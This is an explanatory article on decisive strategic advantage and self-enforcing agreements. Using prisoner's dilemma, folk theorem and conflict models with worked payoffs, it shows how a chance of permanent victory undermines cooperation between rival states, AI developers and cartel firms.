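# Decisive strategic advantage and the breakdown of repeated-game cooperation between rivals

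## What are a decisive strategic advantage and a self-enforcing agreement?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals completely and, if it chooses, permanently. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because doing so is in its own interest, with no outside authority to compel it. The first term comes from writing about advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, and the second comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

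Both ideas matter when rivals try to agree not to develop a dangerous capability. No world government can hold states to their promises, so each side needs its own reason to keep them. Usually, that reason is fear that cheating now will lead the other side to retaliate later. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage by cheating would have little to fear from retaliation.

### Dominance and lesser kinds of lead

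In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He used the term "singleton" for a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the global level. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, so a government could have one and never use it to form a singleton, whether from caution, moral scruples or internal disagreement. This would only partly reassure its rivals, because their safety would depend on its restraint.

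*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that the advantage depends on the opposition at the time. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The entry also treats domination as harder than destruction, because domination may require safety from present and future attacks. On that reading, a state that can devastate every rival but cannot stop them from striking back does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

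An ordinary military lead falls well short of this standard, because the other side can still catch up. Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, from the fission bomb to missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. In all six cases the slower country also succeeded, between one month and five years after the leader.

Commercial head starts also tend to erode, as competitors copy the product or governments tax the leader or break it up. Even a lasting head start does not necessarily bring dominance. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years and silk sold at high prices in Rome, but this did not make any Chinese dynasty dominant worldwide.

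The hardest case to classify is a temporary monopoly of a powerful weapon. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom says it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one. If a state can use such a monopoly to prevent anyone else from ever building the weapon, it has a decisive strategic advantage, even if it never does so. Otherwise it has only a head start. Whether advanced AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage is a question about technology, but the game-theoretic argument assumes only that this is possible.

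### Agreements without an enforcer

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser describes a self-enforcing agreement as one that no judge enforces. The parties decide for themselves whether someone has broken the terms, and a party stops keeping the agreement if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing.

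In game theory, a self-enforcing agreement is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing theirs alone. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who modelled unwritten agreements between a firm and an employee, credited this idea to the game theorist Robert Aumann. In their model, an agreement survives only if the parties are sufficiently better off continuing it than they would be after a break.

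### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of the temptation to cheat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible uses in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners, each of whom can stay silent or confess and implicate the other.

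Two states with a treaty face the same structure. Suppose they have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Each can cooperate by keeping the agreement or defect by cheating. The payoffs below, now standard, come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each cell lists State A's payoff first.

| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
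| State A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. A gets more by cheating in either case, and B faces the same choice. So both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the agreement.

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of the side that cooperates alone (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Axelrod also required R to exceed the average of T and S, here 2.5, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. The units are arbitrary, and one state's points need not be comparable with the other's.

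### Repetition and the shadow of the future

Meeting a fixed number of times does not sustain cooperation if both players reason it through. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both sides defect there. Cooperating in the round before then has no effect on the last round, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It does not apply to an open-ended relationship, because any round may be followed by another. Axelrod wrote of the future casting a shadow back upon the present, and "the shadow of the future" is now the usual term for how much expected later dealings matter to a present choice.

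The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff counts today. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, and a point in the round after that is worth δ². One point in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, one point per round forever is worth 10 points today, and three points per round forever is worth 30.

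Impatience and the chance that there will be no next round both push δ below 1, and their effects multiply. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the relationship will end first, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ignore impatience and use only the chance that the game stops after each round, so a stopping chance of 1 per cent corresponds to a δ of 0.99.

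The discount factor δ depends on the length of a round as much as on a state's patience. If a state values a payoff two years away at half of the same payoff today, and its patience stays the same, δ is about 0.97 when its rival can respond to cheating within a month, 0.71 when the response takes a year, and 0.03 when it takes ten years.

Now let each state follow a severe rule: cooperate until the other side defects, and from then on defect for ever. Axelrod called this permanent retaliation, and other game theorists call it the grim trigger. Against a rival that follows the rule, a state can keep the agreement and receive 3 in every round, which is worth

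3/(1 − δ).

Or it can cheat, taking 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In general, the threshold for δ is (T − R)/(T − P). Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, and at a δ of 0.5 those later losses are worth exactly 2 points today. Delaying the betrayal changes nothing, because the state faces the same comparison in every round. At a δ of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14. At 0.3, keeping it is worth only 4.3 points, while cheating is worth 5.4.

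The threat behind the rule is credible because, once both states are defecting, a state that returned to cooperation alone would get 0 instead of 1. It is also the harshest threat possible in this game, since a state that always defects gets at least 1 in every round. So below 0.5, no strategy can keep both states cooperating in every round.

When the punishment for defecting is milder, players must be more patient for cooperation to hold. Tit for tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, needs a δ of at least two-thirds with these payoffs. Because it forgives a defection as soon as the other side cooperates again, a cheat can alternate between defection and cooperation, earning 5 and 0 in turn.

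A self-enforcing agreement doesn't require goodwill. Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where units on both sides often avoided seriously harming each other between major battles, against their generals' wishes. A British officer taking over a quiet sector learned that the French there fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Tony Ashworth, whose history of the trenches Axelrod drew on, estimated that such arrangements appeared in about a third of British divisions' tours in the line. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could expect the other to respond in kind. In mobile warfare, a unit met a different enemy at each engagement, so restraint in one would not be returned in the next.

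### The folk theorem and its assumptions

The grim trigger supports one particular bargain, but many others are possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that each prefers to the worst the others can force on it.

In the game above, neither state can force the other below 1 point a round. Any pattern of play that averages more than 1 for both can therefore last if δ is high enough. Examples include steady cooperation, which gives each state 3 points a round, and a lopsided treaty under which A may defect every second round while B always cooperates, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible between patient rivals but doesn't predict whether it will happen.

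It also takes several things for granted:

- The same game returns each period. Whatever happened today, tomorrow brings the same choices and the same payoffs.
- Both players survive. Axelrod wrote this into his model, in which neither player can eliminate the other or leave. He also saw what happens when survival is in doubt. Caesar reported that Pompey's allies stopped cooperating with him once they thought his prospects hopeless, and even a manufacturer's best customers start refusing to pay when it looks close to bankruptcy.
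- The punisher can still punish. Survival is not enough for this. A state that had lost its arms and its industry might live on for centuries without being able to take a cheat from 3 points a round down to 1.
- Defection is seen. Axelrod named verification as the special difficulty in controlling nuclear weapons, and noted that trouble in telling explosions from earthquakes had long blocked a ban on all nuclear tests. Occasional mistakes need not be fatal: tit for tat won his first computer tournament of rival strategies, and won again when he reran it with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the other player's last move.

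A decisive strategic advantage ends the repeated game, because the rival is no longer sure to survive or able to punish cheating. In the calculation above, the cheat gets 5 points once and then only 1 point a round forever. If cheating wins permanent dominance, that punishment never comes, and the winner sets the later payoffs.

A high discount factor does not solve this problem. It can account for the chance that a relationship ends for reasons unrelated to how either side behaves, but here cheating itself ends the relationship, on the cheater's terms. Visibility is the only condition that can still hold. The victim may see exactly what its rival has done, but this helps only if it finds out while it can still respond.

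Axelrod noted that games whose ending depends on how the players have behaved had yet to be studied. He expected such endings to favour restraint in at least one respect, since a player who ruins a defenceless partner loses the future benefits of dealing with it. That reasoning holds as long as the partner is worth more alive and independent than beaten. If a state could gain more from permanent dominance than from 3 points a round, its choice depends on the chance that a bid for dominance would succeed, rather than on the 0.5 threshold.

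## What changes when one defection could end the rivalry for good?

Suppose that cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is also a bid for permanent dominance. If the bid fails, the rival survives and retaliates as before. If it succeeds, the winner collects a much larger payoff in every later round.

### The permanent-victory condition

As before, T is the one-round payoff from cheating and R is the payoff from mutual cooperation. Let q be the chance that the bid succeeds. Let W be the winner's payoff in every later round, and F the cheat's payoff in every later round if the bid fails. After cheating, a state can expect an average of

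V = qW + (1 − q)F

in each later round. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δV/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement pays at least as well when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δV. If V is below R, this becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − V).

The formula is the earlier threshold with V in place of P, the payoff from mutual defection. If the bid has no chance of success (q = 0) and F equals P, the two thresholds are the same.

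If V is equal to R or higher, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The cheat gains T − R today and on average loses nothing afterwards, so there is no later cost for patience to magnify. The break-even success chance is the value of q at which V equals R:

q* = (R − F)/(W − F).

Take T = 5, R = 3 and F = 1 from the earlier game, and let dominance be worth 10 points a round.

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Average later payoff, V | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
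|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 22.2% or more | 3.0 or more | None is enough |

The first 10 percentage points raise the required discount factor by 0.15, and the next 10 raise it by 0.26. Just past 22 per cent, cooperation becomes impossible at any level of patience.

A bigger prize lowers the break-even chance. If W is 100, that chance is 2/99, or about 2 per cent. The points measure how much a state wants each outcome, not how much land or income it would have, so a hundredfold gain in resources need not raise W a hundredfold.

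The calculation also covers only one bid. If a very patient state could fail once and safely try again, a chance of success of about 12 per cent on each attempt would be enough, because two attempts would give a 22 per cent chance overall.

A worse penalty for failure works in the other direction. With W at 100 and F at −100, the break-even chance is 103/200, or 51.5 per cent. To keep it at any chosen level q*, the payoff after failure has to be

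F = (R − q*W)/(1 − q*).

With a prize of 100, F must be −94 to keep the break-even chance at one half. Each extra point of prize then requires one more point of punishment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a similar relationship, but with a disaster caused by racing as the deterrent. In its model, the disaster cost needed for the front-runner to pause rises linearly with the gap between winning and losing.

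The prisoner's dilemma itself cannot produce punishments this severe, because a state that always defects gets at least 1 point a round. The punishment must come from outside the game, such as a war or the destruction of the defector's industry, and the victim must still be able and willing to carry it out.

*Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) starts from the puzzle that standard game theory suggests states should cooperate more than the usual one-shot models predict, because they deal with each other repeatedly. The prospect of permanent victory is one possible reason they might not. Garfinkel and Syropoulos point to models in which long-run commitment problems undermine peace, in the extreme case because the victor can eliminate its rival.

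### Why patience can make cheating more attractive

The future still matters to a state considering a bid to win for good. Success removes the punishment for defecting, and the more patient the state is, the more it values winning. A payoff of 10 points in every round after this one is worth 90 points today at a discount factor of 0.9 and 990 at 0.99.

The net gain from cheating, compared with keeping the agreement, is

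(T − R) + δ(V − R)/(1 − δ).

The first part is the immediate gain, which is 2 points in this example. The second is the loss or gain that follows, which grows with patience. The table below gives the total for W = 10.

| Discount factor | 10% chance of success | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | −7.9 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.99 | −106.9 | −17.8 | 71.3 |

A more patient state has more to lose by cheating if the chance of success is 10 per cent, but more to gain if it is 30 per cent. A government that cares about the distant future may therefore be a safer partner than a short-sighted one when the chance of success is below break-even, and a more dangerous one when it is above.

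Repeated play can also strengthen the incentives to compete in models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete.

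An ending that harms both sides has the opposite effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and going too far ahead of safety work risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Greater patience favours restraint in this model. Whether patience helps therefore depends on whether the party that causes a permanent event expects to gain from it, not on permanence alone.

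### Greed and fear

The calculations so far assume that each state is sure the other will comply. A state that isn't sure may cheat even if it would have kept the agreement with a partner it trusted.

Two very patient states care only about their later average payoff, and the gain from a single round hardly matters to them. Dominance is again worth 10 points a round, and the loser gets 0. If both bid for dominance at once, each wins with probability q, and if neither wins, both get 1. One state's average payoffs are as follows.

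| Chance that a bid succeeds | This state's choice | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Comply | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Cheat | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 20% | Comply | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Cheat | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Greed is the temptation to cheat a rival that complies. It isn't strong enough to break the agreement in this example, since 3 points are better than either 1.9 or 2.8. Fear is the reason to cheat when the rival may be cheating too, because a state that complies while its rival bids gives up its own chance of winning and may be dominated.

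These payoffs form a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back.

If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success, complying earns a state 1.1 points more than cheating when its rival complies, and 0.9 points less when its rival cheats. Complying is the better choice as long as the state thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is below 55 per cent. If cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success, complying earns only 0.2 points more when the rival complies and 1.8 points less when the rival cheats, so cheating becomes the better choice once the state thinks the chance of its rival cheating is above 10 per cent.

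In general, a very patient state in this game complies as long as its suspicion is below 1 − q/q*. An agreement can therefore tolerate a good deal of mistrust when q is well below the break-even chance q*, but that tolerance shrinks to almost nothing as q approaches q*.

The loser's payoff drops out of that formula because one state's bid doesn't change the other's chance of winning. In practice it might, for instance if both were racing for the same breakthrough. Suppose a bid by one state halves the rival's chance from 10 to 5 per cent while its own stays at 10. If the loser's payoff is 0, complying is best until suspicion passes 54 per cent. If the loser is dominated and its payoff is −100, that limit falls to 16 per cent. The prospect of being dominated gives a state a much stronger reason to move first, even if it is no more ambitious than before.

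*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when each side has little to gain by exploiting the other, has little to lose by being exploited, and expects the other to cooperate. The prospect of permanent dominance can make all three conditions harder to meet.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008) formally separates two motives for attacking. In the model, two groups choose between peace and attack in each period. The game continues until at least one group attacks, and each then gets a fixed payoff that depends on who attacked. The predatory incentive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. The pre-emptive incentive is the gain from attacking, rather than staying peaceful, when the opponent attacks.

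When both groups know all the payoffs, peace is possible as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Fear of attack doesn't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither group expects one. But if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth, each must wonder whether the other's estimate is low enough to make it attack. Even as the errors shrink towards zero, peace between equals survives only if a group would still choose it when it saw a 50% chance that the other would attack.

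In the example above, this test requires that complying be a side's best choice even when it thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to cheat. The chance that cheating succeeds must then be below half of q*, or about 11 per cent when dominance is worth 10. An agreement therefore passes if that chance is 10 per cent but fails if it is 20 per cent, even though greed alone would not break the agreement at 20 per cent.

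Fear also complicates the case for harsher punishment. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that larger arsenals always help to deter attack when the payoffs are common knowledge. Under uncertainty, they can instead encourage it, because although they make war worse for the attacker, they also make it worse to be caught by surprise. Very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, will typically deter war, while semi-automatic guns may make it more likely.

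Inequality also has mixed effects. It tempts the stronger side to attack, but that side has less to fear from being attacked, and the weaker side has less to gain by striking first. Peace between unequal groups still requires the weaker one to keep enough weapons to inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Leaders who think a rival will soon be able to destroy their deterrent in a first strike may take preventive action, even if no such strike could work. In this model, each side's estimate of q matters as much as the true value, and so does its estimate of what the other side believes.

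Writers on AI have cited greed and fear together before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race to superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, he pointed to both the incentive to race ahead "and the fear that others will act on this incentive".

### Games with a known or random end

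Cooperation can also collapse when both states know which round is the last. Each expects the other to defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies all the way back to the first round. With the payoffs above, two states that reason this way get 10 points each over ten rounds, while cooperating throughout would give them 30 each.

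A known last round arrives whatever the players do, and it destroys cooperation even if neither could ever dominate the other. Making its date uncertain can restore cooperation. Permanent victory is different because cheating itself may end the game. The game may have no final date, so hiding the date does not help, and cooperation can last indefinitely if q stays low enough.

The two problems can occur together. Suppose both states expect that in ten years a new technology will raise a bid for dominance's chance of success above break-even. Both then expect the agreement to fail that year, whatever happens before it. If neither state therefore has anything to lose by cheating in the ninth year, the agreement fails then too. The same reasoning can apply to each earlier year, so the agreement can fail now, while a bid for dominance is still hopeless.

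A third possibility is that the game ends at random. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. In each round, two countries choose normal or accelerated development, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving whatever they choose. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of getting there first. A country that accelerates alone has a better chance. Until AGI arrives, both earn smaller returns from ordinary progress.

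If one country accelerates, the other accelerates from the next round on. The first country therefore has better odds of reaching AGI first for only one round, which helps it only if AGI arrives in that round.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 points more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. In each round of ordinary progress, both countries earn 3 points if they show restraint and 1 if they both cheat by accelerating. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. This example omits the shared risk of disaster that the model includes. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint brings 57 points of ordinary returns before it arrives, while cheating brings about 24, including the value of the better odds. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint brings 3 points and cheating brings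 15.5. Cheating becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds about 20 per cent a round.

Cooperation can therefore hold or fail for the same prize, depending on how likely a cheater is to gain a decisive advantage before its rival responds. If a round is the time the rival needs to notice and react, a shorter round gives the cheater less chance of succeeding within it. How much verification can shorten that time is a separate question.

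### Temporary high stakes

Even a temporary increase in temptation can strain an agreement. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied firms that keep prices high without a binding contract. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market for one period, after which all the firms compete away their profits for good. Demand varies from period to period, and the firms see its current level before they set prices. A boom increases the sales a firm can take by undercutting, but it doesn't change average future demand, so the punishment is no larger.

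Suppose two firms each earn 5 in a normal period and could each earn 15 in a boom, and the two kinds of period are equally common. A firm that undercuts the other doubles its profit for one period, gaining an extra 5 in normal times or 15 in a boom. If the discount factor is 4/7, the firms cannot sustain the full boom price, but they can lower it until each earns 10. Undercutting in a boom then gains a firm 10, which equals the value of the future profits it would lose.

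So the cartel survives by making cheating less rewarding when demand is high. Greater patience also helps, because at a discount factor of 0.6 the firms in this example can keep the full boom price. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this account in American railways in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s, and cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy grew. A later test on manufacturing industries, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices in other industries, as the theory predicts.

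A boom resembles a rise in T, the payoff from cheating for one round. A sufficiently patient player can still be deterred, however large that gain is, because the later punishment remains in place. A chance of permanent victory raises V, and once V reaches R, the threat of punishment no longer deters even a very patient player. The firms in the cartel can also reduce their temptation to cheat by agreeing on a lower price. Two states can't simply agree to make dominance worth less, though they may be able to make it harder to win.

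## Do formal models of lasting victory predict that patient rivals will fight?

Most do, if victory is permanent and peace is costly or hard to guarantee. Economists have modelled countries, litigants and firms that can share a prize peacefully or fight for it, where the winner keeps an advantage afterwards. In these models, rivals who care enough about the future tend to fight, even when they know all the facts and can bargain freely.

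An early example is the two-period model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996). The rivals waste more on conflict when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start out richer and when conflict is more effective. However, they have no option to settle, so the model explains wasteful arming better than it explains why rivals would choose war over peace.

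Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, let rivals choose between settling and fighting. Rivals who settle can divide what is available today, but each gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. That chance is worth more if doing better than the opponent today also means doing better tomorrow. War can then be a rational choice even if neither side has misjudged the other.

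### War as a way out of armed peace

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, give a simple model with no fixed end. In every period, sides A and B compete for a prize worth Y. Each period has three steps:

1. The two sides spend eA and eB on arms. They have no way to make a disarmament contract binding, so they pay for arms whether or not they fight.
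2. A offers B a share of the prize. If B accepts, they divide the prize and meet again in the next period.
3. If B refuses, they fight. War destroys part of that period's prize, worth D. Each side's chance of winning depends on its arms.

The loser can never fight again. The winner therefore takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

Once the two sides have paid for the current period's arms, war is worth a combined

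Y − D + δY/(1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. Peace is worth a combined

Y + δ(Y − eA − eB)/(1 − δ).

Peace is worth at least as much as war when

D ≥ δ(eA + eB)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the damage from a war, which happens once. The right side is the cost of arms in every later period of peace, which grows with patience. War becomes the equilibrium when δ is above

δ* = D/(D + eA + eB).

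Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms and war destroys 30. Then δ* is 30/90, or one third. The table shows each side's expected payoff after paying for the current period's arms, if the two are equally strong.

| Discount factor | Total from peace | Expected total from war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

Peace in this model requires a discount factor of at most 1/3, whereas cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma required one of at least 0.5. McBride and Skaperdas also used these numbers in a laboratory experiment and found that a longer expected future led to more conflict.

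Side payments cannot prevent war in this model, because they only move points from one side to the other. At a discount factor of 0.5, each side expects 85 points from war once it has paid for the current period's arms. To do as well from peace, each side needs 57.5 points of every period's prize, or 115 between them, but the prize is only 100 points. At a discount factor of 0.2, each side needs only 44, which leaves 12 points to bargain over. A binding agreement to disarm would prevent war at any level of patience, because it would remove the recurring spending on arms that makes war attractive.

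Patience becomes even more dangerous when the two sides can choose how much to spend on arms. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms, and war again destroys 30 per cent of the prize, each side spends 30 when δ is one third and 42.5 when it is 0.5. At 0.9, each would spend about 243, more than twice the prize for that period. Spending that much would be worthwhile once, to win the prize permanently, but not every period.

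### Can threats keep rivals disarmed?

In the model above, each side responds only to the current situation, so neither can adopt a rule such as "stay disarmed until the other side arms". McBride and Skaperdas argue that an eliminated rival could not carry out such a threat anyway. They add that where threats could support disarmament, war would probably remain an equilibrium, so greater patience would not clearly favour peace.

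*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023), a revision of their paper on the apparent failure of the folk theorem, allows for these threats. In its model, two countries arm, see each other's weapons, and then choose whether to divide a resource or fight over it. The paper also assumes that diplomacy always leads them to the best available equilibrium, so any remaining war is not a failure to coordinate.

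Suppose first that neither country can eliminate the other, the resource is worth 100 a period and war destroys nothing. Two disarmed countries get 50 each. If one arms slightly while the other has no weapons, it wins the whole 100. Afterwards both arm and fight in every period, which leaves each with an average of 25. The cheater gains 50 once and loses 25 in every later period so, as the ordinary folk theorem predicts, disarmed peace can last if countries are patient enough, which here means a discount factor δ of at least two-thirds.

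Now suppose that, in some periods, the winner of a war can also eliminate the loser permanently by giving up a fixed number of points. A country that breaks a disarmed peace in such a period gets 100 points a period instead of 50 and never faces retaliation. Having to give up the points deters the attack only if the number is at least 500 at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, or at least 5,000 at 0.99. Any fixed number is too small to deter a sufficiently patient country, so when δ is close enough to 1, no equilibrium keeps the peace through a period in which elimination is possible.

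Some cooperation survives until an opportunity for lasting victory arises, which happens at random. Before then, a war would bring only a temporary gain, and the other side could still punish the attacker. But the more likely the opportunity is to arise, the harder it is for the two countries to stay disarmed in the meantime.

The result changes if a defeated country can recover. Suppose that the opportunity to eliminate a rival arises in one period out of ten, and that taking it involves no losses. Suppose also that an eliminated country has a 5 per cent chance of returning in each period, so that it stays out for 20 periods on average. The table compares the average value per period of keeping a disarmed peace with that of breaking it when the opportunity arises.

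| Discount factor | Keep the peace | Break it, loser may recover | Break it, loser never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 79 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 38 | 100 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the peace fails because twenty periods of sole control make up a large part of the future that matters to the winner. At 0.99, the peace holds because the winner cares much more about the fighting that will follow the loser's return. Patience therefore makes peace harder to sustain only if victory lasts. Defeated powers do sometimes return, as Napoleon did after his exile to Elba in 1814, but a decisive strategic advantage would let its holder prevent the loser's return.

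### Price wars between patient firms

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, reached a similar result for firms. In the model, several firms compete in each period and can see one another's financial strength, which rises and falls at random. A firm that earns too little for long enough may go bankrupt, and bankruptcy is permanent. Any firm can start a price war by cutting its price to zero until either it or all its rivals are bankrupt. A sole survivor earns the monopoly profit forever.

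Wiseman proves an "anti-folk theorem". If firms are patient enough, and a firm at its strongest has a high enough chance of winning, every equilibrium involves a price war, which no threat or promise can prevent. The delay before the war starts is negligible to such patient firms, and the war lasts until at most one firm remains.

Suppose two firms could share a profit of 100 points a period by colluding, and either could earn the same 100 alone if it were the only survivor. A firm at its strongest, facing a rival at its weakest, has a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war. The war's temporary losses hardly matter to a very patient firm, so starting the war then is worth about 70 points a period.

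If the two firms colluded forever, each would eventually reach that strong position. Each could wait for its turn, so each would need to expect at least 70 points a period from colluding. Together they would need 140, more than the market can provide.

The weaker firm might offer its rival 70 points a period for ever. But once it became the stronger firm, it would rather fight than keep accepting 30, and its rival knows this in advance. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now.

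Versions of the folk theorem exist for games whose conditions change over time, but they require that the starting position hardly affects what very patient players can achieve. If good and bad years alternate, for instance, a very patient firm cares about its average profit and not about which kind of year comes first.

Bankruptcy violates this requirement because it is an absorbing state, one that a firm can never leave. A firm's strength today therefore affects whether it will exist in the distant future. In the example, each firm needs 70 points when it is at its strongest, so no fixed division of the 100 points is acceptable at every balance of strength.

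Wiseman also describes a more extreme case from Kawakami and Yoshida's *Collusion under financial constraints* (1997). Whichever of two firms undercuts first is sure to win the price war, which lasts for a known time. If the firms are patient relative to the length of the war, each wants to undercut before the other does, so collusion is impossible.

The grim trigger, which for a cartel means a permanent return to ordinary competition, may also fail. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) show in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* that when one firm can ruin another, ordinary competition is sometimes not an equilibrium, because a firm would do better by trying to ruin its rival. The firms then cannot use ordinary competition as a stable punishment.

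The outcome is less clear when firms cannot see each other's finances. Wiseman conjectures that price wars would still break out, since a firm near its peak would expect its rival to be weaker. But in Kawakami's *Collusion and Predation Under the Condition of Stochastic Bankruptcy* (2010), patient firms with private information can keep prices low for a while and then switch to high, collusive ones, so a price war in that model need not continue until only one firm is left.

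Some firms have behaved much as the theory predicts. During a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826, Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point charged nothing and gave its passengers a free dinner. Its poorer competitor collapsed. Around 1900, Southern Bell Telephone rejected a rival's offer to raise rates and stop taking each other's subscribers in Lynchburg, Virginia. These examples don't show how often rivals fight until one is driven out, and Wiseman acknowledges that many more industries have several firms and a stable structure.

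### When patient rivals can keep the peace

Those industries may be stable because their firms are not patient enough to fight. A price war brings losses now and a monopoly later, so a firm that heavily discounts the future may prefer its share of today's profits. But impatience also makes it more tempting to undercut a partner for a quick gain. Wiseman gives one example in which greater patience makes collusion possible and another in which greater patience destroys it. The anti-folk theorem describes what happens as the discount factor δ approaches 1, so we can infer little from it about a firm whose δ is 0.8.

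The threat of new competitors can also keep the peace. A newcomer might risk a price war against a lone monopolist but not against a group of firms that have agreed to fight it together, so each member of the group has a reason to keep the others in business. Wiseman shows that enough patient firms can share a market this way, even when they would fight to the finish if nobody else could enter. Adding a firm can make collusion either possible or impossible, and in one example two or four firms can collude but three cannot.

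Peace is also easier if the rivals earn more together than a single survivor could. Suppose two shops at opposite ends of a street each earn 50 from the customers nearest to them, for a total of 100. If one closed, the other would still earn only 50 because the distant customers would not come, so a shop would gain nothing by driving out its rival, even if it were certain to succeed.

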